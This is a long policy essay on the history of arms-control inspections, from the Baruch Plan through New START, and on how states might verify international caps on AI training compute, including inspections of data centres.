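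Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later that states should first ban the bomb and then work out the controls. In July he told a UN committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. In a February 1947 speech, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), he called the American proposals one-sided and said they came from a wish to secure a monopoly for one country.

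The order of inspection and disarmament mattered a great deal. Under Baruch's plan, inspectors would have learned where the Soviet Union had its uranium mines and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check for a Soviet bomb programme, which did exist. An AI treaty would raise the same difficulty, because an attacker could use a list of data centres as soon as the host handed it over, but the host would benefit from a cap only if its rival kept to it.

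At least on paper, Stalin was less opposed to inspection than Gromyko's speeches suggest. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which he approved a proposal for "special inspection bodies" under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. But in August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

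### What the weaker side had to hide

The complaint about espionage also had a strategic basis. Soviet diplomats in the United States could buy detailed maps, read congressional hearings on the defence budget and drive past many military bases. Americans in the Soviet Union could do little of this, so the United States would have learned more than the Soviet Union from equal inspection rights. When President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the two countries photograph each other's territory from the air, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, dismissed the idea as an espionage plot.

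Soviet secrecy also hid military weakness. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, although he had only a handful that could reach the United States. Inspectors would have exposed the bluff and shown American planners where those few missiles were. Khrushchev conceded in his memoirs that inspectors would have found the Soviet Union relatively weak, and that this might have encouraged an attack.

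In 2020, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating often reveal enough to make the host less secure. The danger is greatest for a state with few weapons, because an attacker who learns where ten missiles are might be sure of destroying them all, but could not be sure of destroying a thousand. A state that has concentrated its AI chips in a few large data centres would have a similar reason to worry.

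### Three inspections or seven

The longest argument about inspection concerned nuclear tests. An underground explosion shakes the ground much like a small earthquake, and seismometers could not always distinguish the two, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* estimates perhaps 100 requests for such visits a year, even if states ignored tremors weaker than a five-kiloton explosion.

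Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, started from a formula of one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists had claimed that their territory had at most 60 such events a year, which would mean 12 inspections. The Americans thought there were more and wanted up to 20 inspections, but better instruments and new research then allowed them to lower the number. The Soviet side rejected the formula. Time wrote that the Russians would regard inspection posts as "espionage" whether Washington asked for 19 or ten.

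In December 1962, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. He believed Dean had already said the United States might accept two to four. President Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the only number Dean had mentioned was between eight and ten. Dean (1963) recalls in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that he answered "emphatically no" when a Soviet deputy foreign minister suggested two or three.

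The misunderstanding hardened both positions. Khrushchev told Kennedy in January that he still thought inspection unnecessary and had offered it only to reach agreement. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records a Soviet diplomat then arguing that the United States had halved its quota because the original number had no basis. He was treating Washington's concessions as evidence that it had never needed so many inspections. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reports that by March Washington had come down to seven and Moscow would not go above three.

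Neither three nor seven inspections a year would have reliably caught a single secret test. If the Soviet Union had 60 unidentified events a year and inspectors chose among them at random, three inspections would have a 5% chance of reaching the one that was a test, and seven would have a 12% chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events. But Dean expected that a quota of three would give the United States only one inspection in practice, because it would never dare to use its last and would face a long argument each time it wanted another.

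The right to insist on a visit probably mattered more than a few extra inspections. Dean describes the Soviet offer as "invitational" and says its wording was so hedged that he could not tell whether inspectors would have an unquestioned right to go. A host that can refuse visits could let inspectors go to the site of every earthquake and still keep them away from the site of an explosion.

Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, suggested a way around the deadlock in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. He noted that nearly three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote places with few military secrets. The United States could accept Khrushchev's three inspections a year for the whole country and ask for two more in the Kuriles alone. Wiesner proposed pooling these into five-year quotas of 15 and 10, with a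 limit on how many the United States could use in one year. If the 60 unidentified events were distributed like earthquakes, about 16 would lie outside the two remote areas. Three random inspections among those 16 would have a 19% chance of finding a given test.

Khrushchev had also offered three unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes", on Soviet territory, which would have spared him from hosting resident foreign observers. Kennedy objected that the proposed sites all lay outside the most earthquake-prone areas, so the stations would help to detect tremors but do little to show which ones were earthquakes. He wanted some near Kamchatka and Tashkent, with visiting observers who would check the sealed seismometers by placing portable ones beside them. The two sides also failed to agree on the number of stations, with the Soviets offering three and the United States asking for seven. Wiesner,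 however, thought the boxes added so little that the United States could do without them.

In April 1963 the United States and Britain tried again, reportedly proposing 30 inspections over seven years (Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*), but this failed too. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which states could detect from outside, but did not cover underground tests. More than a thousand underground tests followed over the next few decades.

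Wiesner could not tell why Khrushchev would not accept more than three inspections. He thought Khrushchev might not want a ban at that point, might be bargaining hard, or might be unable to persuade his own colleagues to accept more. Kennedy had a similar problem with the Senate, which had to approve any treaty.

### Stockholm and the INF Treaty

For the next two decades the superpowers mostly limited what they could count with their own satellites and other sensors, known as national technical means. This changed in 1986 at a conference in Stockholm on military exercises in Europe. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, went there in August to announce that his government would accept on-site inspection, and 35 states adopted the resulting document in September.

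The Stockholm Document required states to announce large exercises in advance. A state that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection, and the host could not refuse. The host had to admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request and let them stay for 48 hours. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

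The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went much further, banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021) recounts that the Soviet Union agreed in principle to intrusive on-site verification at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. The United States presented a draft treaty with a comprehensive verification regime the following March, and the two leaders signed the final version that December.

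The United States, like the Soviet Union, was evidently reluctant to be inspected. American negotiators at first wanted the right to inspect any suspicious site at short notice. When Moscow showed that it might agree, American intelligence agencies and defence companies began to consider what Soviet inspectors could see in the United States, and in August 1987 Washington withdrew the demand. The treaty instead covered a list of declared sites.

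Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) describes the Soviet team that arrived in Utah in June 1988 to monitor the Hercules factory at Magna, where workers had built the Pershing II. The inspectors checked any departing vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile. American inspectors did the same at Votkinsk, a town near the Urals that had been closed to foreigners.

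Votkinsk was the harder case because the factory still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. The Americans therefore installed an X-ray machine to scan missiles inside their canisters on railway wagons. In March 1990 the Soviet side moved missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them, arguing that the two governments had not fully agreed on how to operate the machine. The governments settled the dispute within weeks, and the monitoring lasted until 2001.

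Only the United States and the Soviet Union were parties to the treaty, but many of the missiles stood in allied countries that had no inspection rights of their own. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that inspectors needed these countries' consent. A third state that hosts American chips might have to accept inspectors on similar terms.

### Why Moscow changed its mind

Four influences could explain the change, and comparing the two periods helps to separate them.

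| Influence | 1962–63 | 1986–87 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Khrushchev considered inspection unnecessary | Mikhail Gorbachev wanted more openness and overruled military objections |
| Reciprocity | Kennedy offered the Soviet Union the same rights | Both sides had equal quotas and one factory each to watch |
| Technology | American satellites had only begun to photograph Soviet bases | Satellites had photographed them for 25 years |
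| Wish for the agreement | A partial ban was available without inspections | Moscow badly wanted to remove the Pershing II |

Reciprocity cannot explain why the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in 1987 and not earlier, because Kennedy had offered reciprocal inspection in 1962 without persuading Khrushchev. It probably still helped in 1987, since Gorbachev could tell his generals that Soviet officers would be stationed outside an American factory.

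Technology made secrecy less valuable. Once satellites had shown Washington where the Soviet missile bases were, an inspector visiting one could learn much less that was new. But satellites had provided most of this information by the early 1970s, and Moscow kept refusing inspections for more than a decade.

The wish for an agreement had grown stronger by 1983, when the United States began deploying the Pershing II in West Germany, from where it could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. Soviet negotiators walked out in protest. The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* records that there were no talks on these missiles in 1984, while the deployments went ahead as planned. Gorbachev took office in March 1985. The following year he allowed American scientists to place seismometers around the main Soviet nuclear test site, a larger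 concession than the black boxes Khrushchev had offered. The arrival of a leader who wanted the treaty therefore best explains when inspection became acceptable, though the treaty's detailed terms better explain why two suspicious military establishments could tolerate it afterwards.

### The terms that made inspection bearable

INF inspectors could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. These quotas limited the disruption and how much a rival could learn. The inspecting party gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team was coming, but named the site only after the team had landed. The host then had nine hours to take the inspectors there, which was enough time to put away unrelated documents but hardly enough to hide a missile launcher.

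Each side gave the other a list of proposed inspectors and aircrew, and the host could object to anyone with a record of criminal offences or expulsion. Under the treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, escorts from the host state stayed with the team throughout its visit. Inspectors could bring only agreed equipment, and the host could examine it to make sure it did nothing unconnected with the inspection. If inspectors wanted a photograph, an escort took it with an instant camera and each side kept a print, so the host knew which pictures had left the site.

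The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the two countries signed in 1991, applied similar rules to long-range missiles. Inspectors had the right to confirm the number and type of declared items and the absence of any others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects* show that these checks were limited by size, so a container too small to hold a treaty item could stay closed. To check how many warheads a missile carried, inspectors looked at its front section after the host had covered the warheads, which let them count the shapes without seeing the design. The host chose the covers, though, and in 2005 the US government complained that some Russian covers had made the warheads hard to count.

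The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, extended such protections to undeclared sites. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The host cannot refuse, although three-quarters of the convention's executive council can stop a request they consider abusive. The host may use managed access, which means shielding whatever is unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. It can also limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose at random. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden part is not being used to violate the convention.

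The closest precedent for inspecting a data centre is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no state demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. The host has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. It would be hard to remove every trace of a nerve agent from a factory in that time, but a data centre operator could delete a forbidden training run in minutes. British officials rehearsed managed access at military sites before the convention opened for signature, and found that they could usually protect secrets while letting inspectors do their work, although a rehearsal between colleagues is much easier than a visit by a rival.

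### UNSCOM

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had none of this balance. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and created UNSCOM to make sure it did. Iraq had no right to inspect anyone else, no quota limiting visits and little say over the inspectors' equipment. UNSCOM was also successful, destroying large stocks of chemical weapons and uncovering a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied having.

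UNSCOM depended on governments for specialists, intelligence and a spy plane, which the United States flew for it. Iraq was hiding documents and equipment, so from 1996 UNSCOM also intercepted Iraqi radio traffic to find out who was moving them. The units that hid weapons material overlapped with those that protected Saddam Hussein, so recordings that helped inspectors find missile parts could also help an air force find him.

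In January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had benefited from this eavesdropping. American officials then acknowledged to reporters that US intelligence officers had worked under cover in the inspection teams. In March the Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. The antennas had picked up Iraqi military communications for almost three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. The report relied partly on unnamed officials, but the US government did not seriously dispute that it had collected intelligence through the inspections.

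The dispute was over whether the United States had used UNSCOM only to disarm Iraq. The US government said it had helped UNSCOM to disarm Iraq and had not used it to undermine the regime. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, said he had accepted governments' help only for disarmament. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had resigned in August 1998, said the United States had used UNSCOM for its own ends. Rolf Ekéus, Butler's predecessor, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had pushed for information outside UNSCOM's mandate, including Saddam's whereabouts. It is still unclear how much the intercepts helped American and British planners to choose targets when they bombed Iraq in December 1998.

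Iraq had stopped cooperating in the second half of 1998, and the inspectors left just before the bombing, so the reports did not cause the inspections to collapse. But they confirmed an accusation that Iraq had made for years, and no inspectors from UNSCOM or its successor worked in Iraq until November 2002. The successor employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments.

For a state considering AI inspections, the camera equipment is the most worrying detail. UNSCOM installed it openly for an agreed purpose, and UNSCOM's leaders apparently did not know what else it did. An international body could just as easily install a compromised network tap in a data centre. The INF rule that let a host examine all equipment would have given Iraq some protection, although an examination might miss a well-hidden function.

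### Politics before verification

In past cases, states seem to have objected less to inspections that were narrow and applied equally to both sides. The INF Treaty gave both sides the same rights to inspect a short list of objects and places. The Baruch Plan was broad and would have let the United States keep its bombs during the early stages, and UNSCOM's inspections were broad and one-sided. But the host states also differed in how much they wanted an agreement, so the terms of inspection may have mattered less than they seem to.

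A sceptic could argue that political change came first and verification merely followed. Stalin approved inspection bodies on paper while building a bomb, and Gorbachev accepted real ones once he had decided to end the confrontation. The collapse of the INF Treaty also fits this view. *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) recounts that President Trump announced the American withdrawal in 2018, citing Russian noncompliance, and that the treaty lapsed in August 2019. Its inspections had ended 18 years earlier, and the United States based its accusation on intelligence about a new cruise missile. Inspections under New START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, also stopped when relations broke down.

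This argument is largely right about timing, but the terms still mattered. Gorbachev's decision did not settle what would happen at the gates of Votkinsk, and the United States refused the broadest version of the inspections it had itself proposed. The test-ban talks are the best evidence that terms can decide the outcome, since both leaders said they wanted a full ban but could not agree on the number of visits. Even that evidence is uncertain, because Wiesner doubted whether Khrushchev meant it.

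Negotiators also need workable terms ready when the politics changes. The INF Treaty took nine months from the American draft of March 1987 to signature, which left little time to invent verification methods. Baker points out that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one, and that Washington and Moscow inspected intermediate-range missiles before the long-range missiles that mattered more to them. He therefore recommends building a limited verification system for AI early, with legal powers that governments could expand quickly if they wanted a stricter agreement.

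## Russia and the end of New START inspections

From 2011, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The visits stopped in March 2020 and never resumed. In 2023, Russia cut off almost everything else that allowed the United States to check compliance, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### What the treaty provided

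New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its predecessor, START I, assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that New START instead counted the warheads actually on the missiles. Inspectors therefore had to be able to examine the missiles themselves.

Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. According to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), ten were "Type One" inspections at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were "Type Two" inspections at sites with only non-deployed ones, such as storage depots. In a Type One inspection, the host declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads, according to the department's *Report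 to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025).

Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but inspecting that many could have exposed even small-scale cheating. Suppose Russia had 500 deployed missiles and had put two undeclared warheads on each of 25 of them, adding 50 warheads, or about 3% of the treaty's warhead limit. Ten random inspections would have had a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 25 missiles, and three years of inspections almost an 80% chance. A government that wanted only 50 extra warheads might well have decided that the gain was not worth the risk.

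The rest of the system made each visit more informative. Twice a year, each side gave the other its totals, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, and each side had to report when one moved or changed status. American inspectors no longer watched the gates of the missile factory at Votkinsk, but Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, met at least twice a year to settle disputes.

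By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, about six a day. They were allowed 36 inspections a year in total, so they must have used nearly their whole quota until the pandemic. Inspections continued at that rate through an earlier serious crisis over Ukraine, when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and sanctions followed.

### From a pause to a suspension

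Both governments agreed to stop inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. In mid-2021 they began discussing how to restart them but could not agree on terms, and in February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine.

On 8 August 2022, after the United States gave notice of an inspection, Russia withdrew all its sites from inspection. It relied on a clause, quoted in dfnc.ru's *Temporary Measures*, that allowed a host to exempt sites temporarily "in exceptional cases". In its *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022), the Russian Foreign Ministry complained of unequal access. It said that normal flights between the two countries had stopped, American allies had closed their airspace to the aircraft that carried Russian inspectors, and transit countries had tightened their visa rules, while American inspectors faced no such obstacles in travelling to Russia.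 The ministry also cited the 120,000 new COVID-19 cases a day in the United States. It called the exemption temporary and promised to cancel it once the two sides had solved these problems.

The travel restrictions were real, although the ministry did not mention the invasion that had prompted them. Washington maintained that its sanctions did not prevent Russian inspectors from coming. JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022) quotes Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov, who gave a more political explanation. He said the American notice had triggered the decision and "looked like an outright provocation" in the circumstances.

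The consultative commission was due to discuss the problem in Cairo that November. Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that Russia called off the meeting a day before it was to begin. Russian officials said the order came from the highest "political level", according to Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. A dispute about flights and visas probably wouldn't have needed such an order, and the commission's meeting was the obvious place to settle it.

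In February 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) lists his reasons as British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine. In the same speech he accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and ridiculed the idea of letting Americans inspect such sites, repeating the old fear that inspections help an enemy choose targets. On 28 February Russia stopped sending data and notifications, but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

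The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded in kind. It withheld its data from March 2023 and its notifications from June. The State Department (2023) announced that the United States had also stopped facilitating Russian inspections, partly by revoking inspectors' visas. Moscow had complained about visa obstacles ten months earlier, and Washington was now imposing them deliberately.

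### After the expiry

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did too. The offer did not include verification. President Trump said the offer sounded "like a good idea", but in January 2026 he told The New York Times that "if it expires, it expires", according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. On the day the treaty lapsed, he called for a new and improved treaty instead of an extension. Six days later Russia said it would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. US Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw denied that there was an informal deal to keep them, according to *State Department Official*.

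The leaders of China, Russia and the United States discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. The declaration contains nothing about inspections, numerical limits or AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, and that Putin said the statement would not force anyone to comply. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. The association proposes that all five freeze the size of their nuclear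 forces while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START.

### What satellites can still count

Satellites can still photograph missile silos, submarines in port and bombers on runways, but the images can't show how many warheads a missile carries. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its existing land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could double the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles. Neither country would have to build new launchers, although the work would take months or years and might be detected.

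American intelligence still learned a good deal without inspections. The State Department told Congress in January 2025 that it had high confidence Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. It could not rule out that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, but it acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt about the exact figure. Losing the inspections therefore mainly made it harder for the United States to detect small violations and for Russia to show that it was complying.

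New START's expiry also ended its bans on interfering with the other side's satellites and, with some exceptions, on hiding weapons from them. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal to rebuild arms control around such rules. States would count launchers and bombers using national or commercial satellites, without sending inspectors. A similar agreement for AI could help states count large data centres, but not check what the chips inside were computing.

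### The wider decline

New START was the last of several agreements under which Russia and Western countries inspected each other's forces.

| Agreement | Method of checking | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (1987) | Visits to bases and permanent monitoring of factories | Inspections finished on schedule in 2001; the United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) | Visits to count tanks, artillery and aircraft | Russia stopped taking part in 2007 and withdrew in 2023; NATO members then suspended it |
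| Open Skies (1992) | Unarmed photographic flights over each other's territory | The United States left in 2020, Russia in 2021 |
| New START (2010) | Visits to count warheads and launchers | Inspections stopped in 2020; the treaty expired in 2026 |

Disputes over compliance played some part in this. When the United States left the INF Treaty, it accused Russia of building a banned missile, and when it left Open Skies, it accused Russia of restricting flights near Kaliningrad and Georgia. Russia stopped inspections of conventional forces in 2007 more because of NATO's expansion and American plans for missile defence than because of compliance. Both powers have ended verification arrangements when they no longer liked the bargain.

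Inspections by international bodies have lasted better than those under New START. The International Atomic Energy Agency still works in most of the world, and the Chemical Weapons Convention still has inspectors. But Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, which shows that a host can stop cooperating even with a neutral inspector.

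### Could a host do the same with AI verification?

Russia's practical complaints of August 2022, about visas and airspace, would not apply to remote methods such as devices on network cables or cryptographic proofs, which don't require inspectors to travel. This is an advantage because it removes excuses that may be hard to disprove.

A monitoring device would not have prevented the suspension. The data and notifications that Russia cut off in February 2023 had never required anyone to travel. Moscow stopped them because of the war in Ukraine, and it could have unplugged a device for the same reason.

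| Method | How the host ends it | When the inspecting party notices | What the inspecting party still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Refuses a visit | At the next request | Its notes from earlier visits |
| Device that reports | Unplugs it or blocks its messages | Within hours, if it reports every hour | Earlier signed reports |
| Cryptographic proof | Stops sending proofs | When the next one is due | Earlier proofs, which anyone can recheck |
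| Device that enforces the cap | Has to break the device | Perhaps never, if the attack succeeds | The cap itself, for as long as the device holds |

Only the enforcing device makes withdrawal difficult, because a host that left the treaty would still have chips that would not run above the cap, or that stopped working when their licences ran out. A distrustful government would therefore be least willing to install it. States accept inspectors partly because they know they can send them home, and they would object much more strongly to adopting a method that took away this option.

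Withdrawal would also do harm much faster in AI. Two years after the suspension, the State Department could still say with confidence that Russia had not greatly exceeded the limits, since missile forces change slowly and satellites can partly track the changes. A host with a data centre of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could reach the example cap of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about three days. The inspecting party's knowledge of the hardware would last longer, since a recent chip count would probably stay roughly right for months. The inspecting party could use that count to estimate the worst that the host might be doing.

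The Russian case suggests that a host state may unplug a monitoring device even if it is not cheating. Russia ended verification but promised to keep the limits, and as far as the United States could tell, it more or less did. Treating every interruption as proof of cheating would therefore sometimes be wrong, but never doing so would give a cheating state as much time as it needed.

The parties could at least agree beforehand on how to treat an interruption. Russia's "temporary" exemption from inspections lasted more than six months, until Russia suspended its participation in New START. An AI treaty could limit any exemption to a few days and release the other parties from the cap if reports did not resume. The threat of a race might keep a wavering host in the agreement, but a genuine technical fault could then start one. A grace period of a few days and a quick visit by inspectors would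 reduce that risk.

Some exchanges can also survive a political break if they rest on a separate agreement. In June 2023, the United States was withholding New START notifications but still warning Russia of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Russia had said it would continue its warnings too. Both sides badly want to avoid mistaking a test for an attack, and the warnings reveal little. Notices of serious AI incidents might last for similar reasons, but reports on training runs would probably be among the first to stop.

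Ryabkov has rejected separating arms control from other disputes. He told the Russian news agency TASS in 2023 that Russia could not discuss the issues that interested the United States while the United States set aside those that interested Russia. On 3 February 2026, two days before New START expired, he said that strategic talks would require "far-reaching shifts" in American policy towards Russia as a whole. Russia would make the same demand in talks on an AI treaty that included it.

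### Russia's position on AI and foreign technology

Russia has resisted new international rules on military AI. In December 2023 it was one of four states to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 152 supported. A year later, Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against a resolution on AI in the military domain. Russian diplomats argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. In July 2025, Russia and the other BRICS countries called for governance of civilian AI that centres on the United Nations and respects national sovereignty. Given these views, Russia might accept a UN body's reports more readily than a visit from inspectors.

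Russia is also wary of foreign technology. A presidential decree of March 2022 barred state bodies from using foreign software in their most important infrastructure from January 2025. Putin said in 2023 that Russia could not accept foreign dominance in AI models. In June 2023 the FSB, Russia's main security service, accused Apple of helping the NSA to spy on thousands of iPhones in Russia, which Apple denied. Kaspersky, a Russian security company whose staff were among the targets, later found that the attackers had exploited an undocumented function in Apple's chips. It did not identify the attackers, and thought that Apple might have included the function for testing. Kaspersky's finding was still firmer evidence than Beijing offered against the H20, and it gives Moscow an argument against any American root of trust.

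Russia has no equivalent of China's Huawei. A Taiwanese factory made the best-known Russian processors, Elbrus and Baikal, until the sanctions of 2022, and neither is designed for training large models. Russian companies therefore still want the chips that their government distrusts. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months. With eight AI chips in each server, that would be about 8,900 chips. If all of them were H100s, they could perform about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a month and would slightly exceed the example cap in five weeks. They would also draw slightly less than 10 megawatts, the level above which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to detect a data centre reliably.

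Russia still has very little AI computing power by international standards. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries. Washington and Beijing could therefore begin to cap the largest training runs without Russia. They would have to monitor the AI chips that reached Russia through intermediaries, and China would have to limit its own chip sales to Russia. If either government let a large stock of chips build up there, foreign companies could move forbidden training runs to Russian data centres, and Russia's consent to the cap would start to matter.

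Russia's consent would matter sooner if an agreement covered the military use of AI. Russia can download a capable model someone else has trained and adapt it for drones or cyberattacks with far fewer chips than training one would take, so hardware controls would do little to stop it. As a permanent member of the Security Council, it could also veto any UN penalty for breaking the agreement, whether or not it had signed.

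## Inspecting AI data centres, and whether the United States would accept it

The chips in an AI data centre stay in place, but their work can change within minutes, so inspectors have to check both the hardware and the record of what it has been running. A warhead count under New START, by contrast, stayed accurate until somebody opened the missile again. Nobody has inspected an AI data centre in this way under a treaty, but researchers have described most of the steps. Suppose American inspectors visit a Chinese data centre with 20,000 chips as fast as the H100, to check the example cap of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

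### The visit, step by step

The host state first declares its AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Each state would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, with its location, serial numbers and network connections. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could check the register, but it would also be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because chips in a few known places are easier to disable if a state breaks the treaty.

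One proposal is that inspectors should be able to reach any registered site within 12 hours of leaving an international airport. That is much less than the 108 hours allowed for a chemical weapons challenge inspection, but still enough time to delete a forbidden run.

On arrival, the inspectors compare the chips' serial numbers with the register. At eight chips per server, the site has 2,500 servers. If a pair of inspectors needs two minutes for each server, checking them all takes 83 hours. Checking 300 at random takes ten hours and has a 95% chance of finding a discrepancy if 1% of the servers differ from the register. Scher and Thiergart would then leave cameras pointing at the chips and have both sides monitor the exits. The inspectors would also see the building's locks, guard posts and cooling equipment, information that could help a saboteur.

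Inspectors can check the count against the site's electricity use. The 20,000 chips and their cooling need roughly 20 megawatts, so if the site constantly draws 30, the extra 10 megawatts could be running 10,000 more chips in another hall.

Inspectors also trace the network cables. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into pods of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. Training a model with 100 billion parameters across several pods would require them to exchange about 200 gigabytes of updates at every step. Each exchange would take 27 minutes over a one-gigabit connection, so 100,000 steps would take five years. The same connection could easily carry the text of thousands of conversations with customers. Inspectors could check the limit by looking at the equipment, without reading any code. But some newer training methods let pods exchange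 updates only once every 500 steps, which would cut the five years to four days. The limit would also hinder permitted services that handle images or video.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting a fingerprinting tap on the connection between the data centre and the outside world, rather than between servers. Inspectors would check that no other cable bypasses the tap, and in doing so would learn where to cut the site off from outside networks.

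Inspectors then pick random entries from the host's log of jobs and check that the chip-hours add up. The log may also reveal who the customers are and which research the host considers urgent.

For some of these jobs, a trusted computer repeats part of the work, perhaps in the neutral data centre that both sides guard. It needs the host's code and weights. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government might one day consider these as sensitive as the locations of its nuclear weapons. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes that confidential data never leave the host's building, even encrypted. Isolated computers there would compare the results and release only an agreed answer.

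The draft treaty would require the host to reveal far more than a pass-or-fail result. Before any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the host would have to show an international technical body all its training code and data under supervision. The body could also ask for the finished model. Inspectors could not take storage devices out of the building.

Finally, inspectors interview the staff, preferably on neutral ground. An engineer might reveal a project that appears in no log. Baker and colleagues think that states could introduce interviews with relatively little preparation, though their value depends on how well the people involved can lie. The inspecting party would also learn which of the host's engineers are talented and unhappy, which is useful to an intelligence service.

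### What managed access can protect

Managed access, the shielding of whatever is unrelated to the treaty, works better for some of a data centre's secrets than for others:

| Possible leak | What the host can do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Forbid inspectors to connect devices or remove storage | An inspector who reads the code can remember an idea from it |
| Customers' data | Replace names in the log with code numbers | The size and timing of jobs may identify a large customer |
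| Security weaknesses | Escort inspectors and cover control screens | Inspectors have to see the cables and exits |
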